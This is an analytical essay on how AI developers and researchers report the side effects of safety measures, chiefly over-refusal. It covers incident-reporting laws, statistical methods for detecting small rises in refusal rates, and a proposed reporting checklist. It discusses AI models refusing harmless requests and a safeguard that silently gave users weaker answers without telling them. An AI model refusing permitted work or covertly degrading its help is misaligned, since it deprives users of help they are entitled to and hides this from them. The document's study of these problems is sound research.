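System cards mostly describe tests before release. Afterwards, governments and volunteers collect reports of incidents. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only four jurisdictions had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI by November 2025:

- China requires companies to give users a way to report problems, and to report illegal content to the government.
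- The European Union's AI Act will, once implemented, require companies to report "serious incidents" to national regulators.
- California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state, and creates a hotline for the public.
- South Korea has a mandate as well.

There was no agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim use the word for events that caused real harm and for near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. Some refusals would qualify. If a nurse asks a model for the maximum dose of a drug, the model refuses, and the delay injures the patient, that is a harm event. If the nurse finds the dose in a handbook just in time, it is a near miss. If a model refuses to tell a pupil how fireworks get their colours, a regulator would not count that as either.

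An ordinary refusal probably wouldn't count as a "serious incident" in Europe or as a safety incident in California. In China, it might well count as a "problem" that a user could report to the company, but the company would have no reason to pass it on as illegal content. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) proposes a broader scheme that would collect reports of model failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour from developers and users. Under that scheme, a wrongly refused request could count as a failure.

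Severity is a poor test for this kind of harm because over-refusal mostly causes many small losses. A single refusal to explain a blood test result is trivial, but a million of them may do more damage than one serious incident. A scheme that covers only serious events, one at a time, will miss the combined harm of these refusals.

Incident reports could even make over-refusal worse, because a developer who wants fewer reported incidents can make its model refuse more. If nobody reports the extra refusals, the record will show only an improvement. There is no evidence that developers do this to improve their incident records, but they do tighten refusals in response to other measurements. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI adjusted when its November models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. Judging that change would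 require the number of harmless requests the models refused before and after it.

The legal duties that developers describe also mainly concern dangerous models. Anthropic says its framework for complying with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI documents how it assesses and reduces "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from a powerful model. Assessing that risk wouldn't reveal harms caused by a safeguard, such as a filter that stops a thousand toxicologists from getting help.

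Volunteers run several public databases, and the AI Incident Database is among the best known. Anyone can submit a report, but Wei and Heim point out that the databases lack industry support and often lack the details needed to learn from an event. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society groups.

People could also complain directly to the developer, but not every developer has a channel for this, and the existing forms don't always ask what harm occurred. Wei and Heim think this loses valuable information. By contrast, US authorities receive reports of harm from farm pesticides through workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories, because no single group sees all the cases. Knowledge of refusals is similarly scattered. A lawyer knows about the refused summary of an assault case and a chemist about the refused molecule, and neither has much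 reason to tell anyone.

### Waiting for complaints or looking for harm

People complain only when they notice that something went wrong. Suppose two filters each spoil 1,000 harmless requests a day. The first displays a notice, and 2% of the affected users complain. The second gives a worse answer without a notice. The developer will receive 20 complaints a day about the first filter and none about the second, even though the second does at least as much damage.

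Fable 5 had a safeguard of the second kind. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a passage about it from the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic had added measures to make Claude less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, including designing chips for them, without notifying the user. Its stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development.

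The safeguard was meant to make Claude less useful to a rival laboratory, so that effect wasn't a collateral harm. But any such safeguard will sometimes misjudge a request. A university researcher building a small translation model could have received poor advice, followed it and blamed the experiment. The researcher couldn't have filed a complaint without knowing that the safeguard was responsible.

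People learned of the safeguard from the card, where Anthropic had disclosed it. After an outcry, the company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison reports that it then made the safeguard visible, so that users would see each time a flagged request went to the weaker model and programmers would get a reason. Willison welcomed this but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Making the safeguard visible lets people report misjudged requests, but doesn't reduce the number of them.

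Complaints are also a good reason to investigate, but they can be right about a harm and wrong about its cause. In July many users insisted that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Within a day, paddo writes, an outside benchmarking firm had tested it and found that the weights were unchanged and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8.

Complaint counts are also hard to interpret. If they double in a month, the filter may have become stricter, the product may have gained users, or a popular post may have led more people to complain. Testing each version on a fixed set of requests avoids this problem.

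Anthropic's sample of defensive cybersecurity conversations has some of the advantages of both complaints and testing. Real users wrote the requests, so researchers didn't have to guess what defenders ask, and the number of conversations is known. However, a sample of past conversations leaves out people who gave up on Claude after too many refusals, and the filters may have harmed them most.

### Which of medicine's causes apply to AI?

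In medicine, harms went unreported partly because researchers designed trials around the hoped-for benefit. The same thing happens in AI, and the evidence for this is fairly good for steering. Siu and colleagues write that steering evaluations often look at one behaviour at a time, such as bias, and ignore the effects on others. Only two of the 12 papers in Goyal and Daumé's review tested closely related behaviour. A team trying to reduce flattery will naturally measure flattery, but may never think to check the model's political views.

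Lack of space explains very little of why harms go unreported. A system card for a major model can run to hundreds of pages, and its publisher decides its length. Conferences limit the length of papers, but it is standard to post a longer version online, as Wei and Heim did to include their extended discussion and appendices. Reporting over-refusal takes one extra column in a results table.

Commercial interest can give developers reasons to play down these harms or to report them. A company that sells a model also runs most of the tests in its system card and chooses which results to emphasise, much as drug companies do. But refusals annoy customers, who can switch to a competitor the same day, so developers have a reason to reduce over-refusal and advertise the result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), part of the launch of GPT-6 Astra, lists a reduction in unnecessary refusals among the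 seven most important things to know about the model's safety. Drug companies have less reason to compete on reducing a rare harm, because a patient can't easily tell that a drug caused it.

This pressure probably explains why developers report over-refusal more readily than other collateral harms. Customers notice a refusal at once, but they are unlikely to notice that a model's answers have become less varied. The same pressure also encourages developers to report the most flattering figure, such as a rate of 0% with the filters off instead of the rate with them on. That doesn't show that anyone chose the test for that reason. Anthropic also published the 5.1-point gap between Fable and Mythos, which doesn't flatter the product that most people can buy.

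The last cause, and perhaps the most important, is limited access. To measure what safety training does, researchers need the same model without it. Anthropic has such versions of its models, which it calls "helpful-only", and lets some external evaluators test a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. It doesn't offer the helpful-only versions to the public because they would help anyone with harmful requests. Researchers in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos, but comparing it with Fable shows only the effect of the filters.

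As a result, independent researchers mostly study small open-weight models, where they can do the safety training themselves, and the developers of the largest models are left to examine their own. Outside testers can get the model versions they need for comparison when a developer agrees. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing one set of weights in three configurations: with all the biology safeguards, with the external filters off, and with neither filters nor model-level biology safeguards. SecureBio was asked to assess the risk of biological misuse and how well the safeguards worked, and it had less than three weeks between receiving access and delivering its final report. A tester could also run a set of harmless biology questions through the same configurations to measure how many legitimate requests each layer of safeguards blocks.

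## How many tests does it take to rule out a harm?

Suppose a model answers 80.0% of 1,000 exam questions correctly before safety training and 77.6% afterwards. The researchers run a significance test, find that chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and report "no significant drop". The result is consistent with anything from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.2, but many readers will think the model lost nothing.

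That range is a 95% confidence interval, the set of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in 95% of studies. A drop is statistically significant if the whole interval lies below zero. If the interval includes zero, the model may have lost nothing, or the exam may have been too short to detect the loss.

### Where the 3.5 points and the 2 points come from

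A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the exam. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. If the model would get a share *p* of the whole pool right, its score on *n* questions typically misses *p* by about one standard error:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.16/1,000), or 1.265 percentage points. When researchers test two models separately, both scores have this error, and the standard error of the difference is √(1.265² + 1.265²) = 1.79 points. Chance errors stay within 1.96 standard errors 95% of the time, so two equally good models can differ by 1.96 × 1.79 = 3.5 points through chance alone.

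The margin shrinks if both versions answer the same questions, because only the answers that change can affect the difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers change. If the training did no good or harm overall, each change is equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right, like a coin toss. In 100 tosses, heads minus tails has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. Chance can then produce a difference of 1.96 × 10 = 19.6 questions, or about 2 percentage points.

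In the opening example, suppose that 62 answers went from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right. The net loss of 24 is more than the 19.6 needed for significance, so a paired test finds a significant drop, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.4 points lost. The unpaired test is valid but less sensitive, so a team that would rather not find a harm can easily avoid finding one by using it.

Scores on small tests can vary a lot by chance. When Sun and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter model safer, it went from solving about 66 of 166 programming problems to about 56. If the two scores are treated as independent, they are consistent with anything from a loss of 16 percentage points to a gain of 4. Someone with the results for each problem could probably narrow that range.

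### Zero refusals and the rule of three

When a harm never occurs, *p* = 0 and the standard error formula gives a margin of error of zero, which would mean complete certainty. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the usual approximations don't work in this case, and that medical authors commonly give no interval. Anthropic also gave no interval for Fable 5.1's 0% refusal rate.

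If none of *n* patients had a given adverse event, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/*n*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, quotes this "rule of three" from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

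The derivation is short. If a model refuses a share *p* of harmless prompts, the chance that it answers all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Qwen 2.5 72B refused none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but its true refusal rate for such prompts could still be 3/250 (1.2%), or 12,000 refusals per million prompts.

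| Harmless prompts, none refused | Highest plausible refusal rate | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

(Software may give a limit nearer 1.5% for 250 prompts. The exact two-sided interval in *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, allows a 2.5% error at each end instead of 5% at one.)

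These limits apply only to requests like those in the test, not to everyday ones.

Surgeons have the same difficulty when no harm has been recorded. Eypasch looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series. The rule gives 12% for 25 patients.

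The upper limit is a worst case, not an estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it to compare interventions. For example, a model that refused none of 100 prompts has an upper limit of 3%, while one that refused 20 of 1,000 has an upper limit of about 2.9%. Ranking the models by these limits would place the first below the second, even though the first refused nothing.

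*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for combining the zero count with prior knowledge, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". If five earlier versions of a model each refused about 0.5% of such prompts, an upper bound of 1.2% looks too pessimistic for the sixth. But new safety training may change the sixth version's refusal rate, and the developer's prior may be too optimistic. The rule of three doesn't use a prior, so everyone who applies it to the same results gets the same answer.

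### Detecting a rise from 2% to 3%

Most models refuse some harmless prompts even before an intervention, so researchers usually need to know whether the refusal rate rose. Drug-safety researchers faced the same problem in *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller. They planned for 1,250 patients, enough to put the risk of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But they expected about 16 cases even if the drug caused none, so they added comparison groups.

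The number of prompts needed depends on the power of the test, which is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of prompts for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0291 = 0.0487 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so *n* is about 3,800. With that many prompts, one study in five would still miss the rise. Because the difference is squared, detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

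Few tests are this big. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculated that a set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points. When Kaplan fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice, its refusals of those requests fell from 87% to 79%, which was within the noise. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuning lowered refusals by 31 points, and the 8-point drop may well have been real too.

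Giving both versions the same prompts can greatly reduce the number needed. In the formula, the bracket becomes the share of prompts whose result changes, minus the squared difference:

| Newly refused | Newly answered | Prompts needed to detect a rise from 2% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 1.9% | 3,800 (the versions' refusals are unrelated) |
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 1,600 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 800 |

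Two versions of one model usually refuse many of the same prompts, so the lower rows are more realistic. In Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons between different models on a public leaderboard. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 gaps were too small to resolve with the number of questions used, including every gap of two points or less.

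Kotawala also warns about a shortcut for planning paired tests, which is to take the number from an ordinary sample-size calculator and reduce it according to how closely the two models' results agree. With three of the five calculators and formulas Kotawala tried, this gave 515 questions in a case that needed 1,028. A team using the shortcut would start with about half the questions it needed and could easily find "no significant drop".

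Repeating each question also helps, since a model may answer it correctly one time and incorrectly the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models have to differ by about 11 points on it for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even make the results less precise.

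### How much loss is acceptable?

A test can show that a model's loss is smaller than some amount that matters, but not that it is exactly zero. Trialists call the largest loss they will accept the non-inferiority margin, and they set it before they see the results. A new version of a model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below the margin.

In this invented example, the margin is two points of accuracy, both versions answer the same questions, and one answer in ten changes:

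| Questions | Measured change | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | −0.5 points | −1.5 to +0.5 | Passes |
| 1,000 | −0.5 points | −2.5 to +1.5 | Inconclusive |
| 16,000 | −1.0 points | −1.5 to −0.5 | Passes, with a definite loss |

The first two results have the same measured loss, and a paper could report "no significant drop" for both, but only the larger test rules out a loss of more than two points. The third result is a significant drop, which the researchers should report even though they had agreed to accept it.

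Ding and colleagues allow a steered model to lose at most two points in accuracy. This rule would work as a non-inferiority test only if the whole confidence interval for the loss, not just the measured loss, had to stay within that limit.

If the intervention does no harm, about 2,000 questions give it an 80% chance of passing with a two-point margin. A one-point margin requires about 7,800. This gives developers a reason to choose a wide margin, so they should explain their choice in terms of what users would lose. Even a one-point margin for over-refusal would allow up to 10,000 extra refusals per million harmless requests.

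Kaplan takes a related approach by reporting how large a change each finding of "no change" could have missed. Some results ruled out a change of more than five points in either direction, and others did not. Kaplan acknowledges planning around the five-point limit informally, then adopting it for these reports without having formally fixed it before the measurements. The paper gives the intervals, so readers can apply a stricter limit.

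### Twenty harms and one false alarm

A team that tests for many harms faces the opposite danger of finding one that isn't there. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the team tests 20 unaffected measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This assumes the measures are independent. Related measures, such as two maths exams, would tend to give false alarms together, which makes the figure somewhat lower. A careful developer could therefore report a harm that doesn't exist, while a competitor that ran only one test would probably report none.

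The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result has to meet a 0.25% threshold. This makes sense for someone claiming 20 benefits, but it makes real harms harder to find. Detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 3% would then take about 7,300 prompts per version instead of 3,800. With 3,800 prompts, the chance of detecting that rise would fall from 80% to about 41%. A developer could hide a harm by adding 19 irrelevant measures and correcting for all of them.

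Drug trialists rarely adjust for the number of significance tests they run on adverse events. Of the 84 trials in Phillips and colleagues' review that ran such tests, only three made the adjustment. Most of the 184 trials in the review also gave no confidence intervals for differences in adverse events, so readers couldn't judge how uncertain those differences were.

The trial guidelines avoid most of the problem by recommending fewer statistical tests. Ioannidis and colleagues recommend reporting counts for every type of harm in each group and clearly separating planned analyses from those added later. The main CONSORT checklist also calls for a confidence interval for each planned outcome. Researchers then use formal tests mainly for harms they named beforehand.

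A developer might name over-refusal, maths and programming in advance, test those three formally and correct for three tests. For the other 17 measures, it would publish counts and confidence intervals. By chance alone, about one of those 17 intervals will exclude zero, so a surprising result there is a reason to test again with new prompts. If the first result was a fluke, the second test has only a 2.5% chance of showing a significant harm.

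Comparing many models raises the same issue. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models, or 15 pairs, and concluded that claims about which model is better need both paired questions and a correction for multiple comparisons.

### False precision

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent and that the scores are right. If either assumption is wrong, a narrow interval can be badly misleading. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation methods are 40% to 60% too small.

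Tests are often less informative than their number of questions suggests because some questions are near-copies of others. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, it will probably also refuse to explain how to terminate one, so the second prompt adds little information. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error about three times larger on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. DROP was therefore about as informative as a test with 1,000 unrelated questions. OR-Bench has a similar structure, with up to five rewrites of each harmful prompt.

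Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose a set of 250 prompts consists of 50 ideas, each phrased in five ways. If *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the set gives as much information as about 83 independent prompts. If the five phrasings of each idea always get the same response, it gives only as much as 50, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% instead of 1.2%.

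Running the same 250 prompts ten times shows how much the model's responses vary, but as Wang points out, it can't show how the result would change with different prompts. The 2,500 responses therefore aren't equivalent to testing 2,500 independent prompts, and an error bar based only on repeated runs leaves out the variation between prompts.

Training runs also vary, and adding more prompts doesn't reduce that variation. In the earlier invented comparison of safety data with neutral data, the safety data lowered scores by an extra 4, 1 and 1 points with three random seeds. The average is 2 points, with a standard error of 1. Three runs give such a rough estimate of the variation that the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on each side of the average, instead of 1.96. It runs from a loss of 6.3 points to a gain of 2.3.

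A judge's mistakes can distort a refusal rate and hide a change in it. Suppose a judge catches 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 5% of proper answers. A true rate of 2% will look like 6.7%, and a true rate of 3% will look like about 7.6%. Testing a million prompts would make the interval around 6.7% tiny, but the figure would still be wrong. The mistakes also shrink the measured rise and add noise, so detecting it would take about 14,400 prompts per version instead of 3,800. Researchers can correct the rates if people check a sample of the judge's decisions, but the corrected interval also has to include the uncertainty from that sample.

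Kaplan is less concerned about judges. The automatic judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's study, and Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel out if they are the same before and after a change. That is reasonable when the model's style stays the same. But if safety training makes a model more apologetic, a judge that matches responses against a list of phrases may count the extra apologies as new refusals.

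Even an accurate interval describes only the setting the researchers tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether it would seek more resources or influence than a task needed. With reasoning on, its rate of acceptable answers was within three points of the rate for a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off it was 30 points lower.

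## What would an equal reporting standard contain?

An equal reporting standard would require researchers to report what an alignment intervention damaged in as much detail as what it improved. Medicine has such a standard on paper, and most of it carries over to AI with small changes. The nine items in this table are a proposal that draws on the 2022 harms checklist by Junqueira and colleagues and the general checklist for trials from CONSORT (2025).

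| What researchers would report | Adapted from |
|---|---|
| The main harms in the abstract, next to the benefits | 2022, item 1b |
| Which harms they planned to test for, named before the experiment | 2022, items 2b and 6a |
| How they looked for harms they had not planned to measure | 2022, item 6c |
| The comparator and the operating point | 2025, items 13 and 24a; Ding and colleagues for the fixed operating point |
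| Benefits and harms for the same versions of the model, with each version given the same prompts | 2022, item 16 |
| Counts, absolute change and a confidence interval for each harm | 2022, items 17a and 17b |
| Results by language and type of user | 2022, item 18 |
| Zero, where they looked for a harm and found none | 2022, item 17c |
| Which results they left out, why, and where to find the data | 2022, item 17a2 |

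Researchers can give two versions of a model the same prompts. Medicine has no exact counterpart, because doctors running a trial usually can't give one patient both treatments.

### Adapting the items to AI

Junqueira and colleagues want harms reported in the abstract because many readers can't get past a journal's paywall. AI papers are mostly free, but plenty of people still read only the abstract. One abstract they reprint as a model, from a trial of iron infusions in pregnancy, reports serious adverse events in 16 of 958 women in one group and 13 of 976 in the other. They also want the abstract to say so if no harms were assessed. An AI reporting standard could likewise require teams to disclose that they didn't test for over-refusal, even though it can't make them run the test.

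Naming harms in advance means registering the prompts, the judge and the largest acceptable loss. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, includes a sample text that could serve as a template. In it, a developer registers beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at fixing laboratory problems. A team doing refusal training could similarly register that it will accept a rise in refusals only if the whole confidence interval for the rise stays below two percentage points.

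Registration also separates what a team predicted from what it found unexpectedly. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which simulated groups of people who had instructions to avoid harm, reports that the data supported none of the registered hypotheses in its first phase. It then presents an unexpected result in a separate section, which is good practice. But it also makes that result the study's main contribution, which puts a lot of weight on a finding the team did not predict.

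People have to read a model's answers to find harms that nobody planned to measure. They could read a random sample from the versions with and without safety training, shuffled together and unlabelled, since someone who knows which version had the training may find the faults they expect. Trial authors likewise have to report whether the people who assessed harms knew which treatment each patient had received. Reading blind is not much work. For *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of small models with some of their layers removed, one author labelled 240 responses without seeing which model or method had produced them, to check an automatic refusal detector. The detector agreed with the labels 92% of the time and slightly undercounted refusals.

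The same study shows why benefits and harms have to be measured on the same versions of a model. Its original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. With some layers removed and one kind of retraining, it refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. Results on the harmless prompts alone would show a large improvement and miss the drop in refusals of unsafe prompts. So a paper that claims to reduce over-refusal has to report harmful answers too, just as a paper on refusal training has to report over-refusal.

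A description of the comparator and operating point includes the test conditions: the exact model versions, the system prompt, any filters and the question format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example in which the format mattered. OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one answer. When the test's makers used their recommended format, which requires picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format hid o3's gain over o1 and could hide a loss in the same way.

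Absolute changes matter because relative ones can make the same result look large or small. In the albiglutide trial that Junqueira and colleagues reprint, severe low blood sugar affected 31 of 4,717 patients on the drug and 55 of 4,715 on placebo. The rate was 44% lower on the drug, a difference of half a percentage point. Reporting the counts lets readers calculate both the relative and the absolute change.

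Combining different outcomes can also hide a harm, as when a clinical trial records a migraine as a headache. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) classifies answers to harmless requests as helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. It treats both kinds of compliance as desirable, so readers need all four counts to see whether helpful answers have become unhelpful.

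Breaking results down by language can change how a benefit is interpreted, as well as a harm. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were language deflections or failures to produce a usable answer. A fall in harmful answers in Hindi might therefore mean that the model has become worse at Hindi. In larger models, most non-harmful answers were genuine refusals. Junqueira and colleagues advise authors to state which subgroups they examined, why, and whether they predicted the direction of any difference between them, because few trials are large enough to detect such a difference.

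The last item covers the raw data. A reanalysis of patient records from six trials of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, cited by the EQUATOR Network, found evidence of important harms missing from the published reports. AI researchers can share such data more easily, since test prompts and answers contain no medical records. Harmful answers and some harmless biology prompts are harder to share. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

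### What changes with the intervention

For safety fine-tuning, readers also need the training recipe: how many safety examples the team used, what it mixed in with them, how many passes it made over the data, and whether it changed all the weights or trained only a small correction to them (LoRA). The same refusals damaged reasoning badly under full fine-tuning but hardly at all under LoRA, so the number of examples isn't enough on its own. The team would also report the result for each random seed and for a control run on neutral data. *Refuse without Refusal* is a good model for the breadth of testing. It compares three ways of writing the safety examples, using measures of false refusals, six ability tests and four jailbreak tests, and finds no consistent difference in ability.

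For refusal training, the team would need harmless prompts, not used in training, that match the harmful ones in wording and subject. A second set of everyday requests would show how much ordinary users lose.

For steering, the team would report a curve across strengths, since results at a single strength do not capture the full trade-off, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose harmful answers fall from 12% to 4% at strength 1 and to 3% at strength 2, while refusals of harmless prompts rise from 2% to 3% and then to 9%. A reader would want to know why anyone should use strength 2, since it reduces harmful answers by only one more percentage point and adds six points of refusals. A table for strength 2 alone would omit this comparison. The team should still mark the strength it recommends.

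### A filled-in report

Suppose a team gives a chat model refusal training and tests it before and after, with no system prompt and no filters. Beforehand, the team names over-refusal and losses in maths and programming as the harms to test for, and sets a limit of two percentage points on each. The harmless prompts it uses to test for over-refusal all resemble harmful ones.

| | Before | After | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
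|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 48 of 400 (12.0%) | 12 of 400 (3.0%) | −9.0 (−12.6 to −5.4) |
| Harmless prompts refused | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | +1.0 (+0.2 to +1.8) |
| • in English | 36 of 2,000 (1.8%) | 48 of 2,000 (2.4%) | +0.6 (−0.3 to +1.5) |
| • in Spanish | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) | 42 of 1,000 (4.2%) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.4) |
| • from users who state a profession | 15 of 600 (2.5%) | 27 of 600 (4.5%) | +2.0 (−0.1 to +4.1) |
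| Harmless prompts answered in the wrong language | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 (true rates could be up to 0.1%) |
| Maths problems solved | 3,280 of 4,000 (82.0%) | 3,240 of 4,000 (81.0%) | −1.0 (−2.7 to +0.7) |
| Unplanned finding: needless advice to see a doctor | 3 of 200 | 17 of 200 | Not tested |

The intervals treat the two versions' results as unrelated, so a paired analysis would probably narrow them.

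The rise in over-refusal stays within the two-point limit, because its whole interval is below 2. The maths result is inconclusive, because although the measured loss is also one point, a loss of 2.7 points remains possible. Over-refusal seems to rise more for Spanish speakers than for English speakers, but the 1.2-point difference could be chance, since its interval runs from −0.6 to 3.0.

Two people made the unplanned finding by reading 200 random pairs of answers to everyday questions without knowing which version wrote which. They noticed that one version kept telling people to consult a doctor, even when the question was about stiff new shoes. Because they spotted the pattern before counting it, the team reports the counts without a significance test and plans to repeat the check on new prompts.

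The team would add three notes under the table. It trained the model with three seeds, and the table shows the version it released; the other two versions refused 81 and 102 of the harmless prompts. It left out the programming result because the test software crashed on a third of the problems. It has posted all the answers, including the incomplete programming ones, except the harmful answers, which an outside laboratory has checked.

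The abstract could then read:

> Refusal training cut harmful answers from 48 to 12 in 400 harmful requests. Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose from 60 to 90 in 3,000, or one extra refusal per 100 prompts (95% interval 0.2 to 1.8). Maths accuracy fell by 1.0 point, though a loss of up to 2.7 points is possible. An unplanned check found that needless advice to see a doctor rose from 3 to 17 in 200 answers.

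An abstract that reported only benefits would have left out everything after the first comma. The words "such prompts" also matter, because everyday requests would presumably get far fewer extra refusals.

### Room in the existing documents

AI researchers already have many forms, so a new one would probably go unread. It would be easier to add the nine items to documents that people already write.

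*Model cards* are the oldest of these. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a standard summary to accompany each model, with results broken down by group. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data and quantitative analyses. The template works well for reporting results by language and type of user. But according to *EvalCards* (2025), it has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations, so it also has no obvious place for the harms of safety measures.

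*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for scientists who use machine learning as evidence, for example to find out how predictable children's lives are. Its 32 items cover topics such as baselines, tuning, uncertainty and the settings in which a result might not hold, but none covers harm done by an intervention. The checklist also excludes research that develops new methods, including most papers on refusal training or steering, though Kapoor and colleagues think parts of it could be useful there.

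*STREAM* comes closest to such a standard. Its 28 criteria cover which safeguards were on during testing, how many times the team ran each test, how uncertain the scores are and what evidence would overturn the conclusions. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The first version applies only to tests of chemical and biological abilities, but McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly straightforward to extend to other subjects. A developer that already reports how well its model answers dangerous biology questions could add a row for how well it answers harmless ones.

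*Conference checklists* reach the most researchers. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires one with every paper. Its *2022 Paper Checklist Guidelines* (2022) require authors to answer whether the claims in their abstract match their results, and say the abstract should state important limitations. Authors have room to report more, because neither the checklist nor the appendices count towards the nine-page limit in NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026). ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for conferences on language technology, also exempts the limitations section from its page limit.

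| Item | Where it could go | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in the abstract | NeurIPS question on claims | Whether the abstract gives the main harm as a number |
| Harms named beforehand | STREAM criteria on thresholds and preregistration | The largest acceptable loss |
| Search for unplanned harms | A new section in the model card | How many answers people read, and whether they knew the version |
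| Comparator and operating point | STREAM criterion on active safeguards; REFORMS item on baselines | The same model without the intervention |
| Same versions and prompts | Evaluation data in the model card | One list of prompts for both versions |
| Counts, absolute change, interval | REFORMS items on metrics and uncertainty | One row for each harm |
| Language and type of user | Quantitative analyses in the model card | Refusal counts for each group |
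| Zeros | Quantitative analyses in the model card | Rows for harms that did not occur |
| Omitted results | REFORMS items on data; the paper's appendix | The reason and a link |

Having to fill in the forms by hand is an obstacle. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards* that researchers have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. They built a system that assembles the record from existing sources, covering 5,816 models and about 100,000 results. It found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers could seldom compare a developer's figure with anyone else's.

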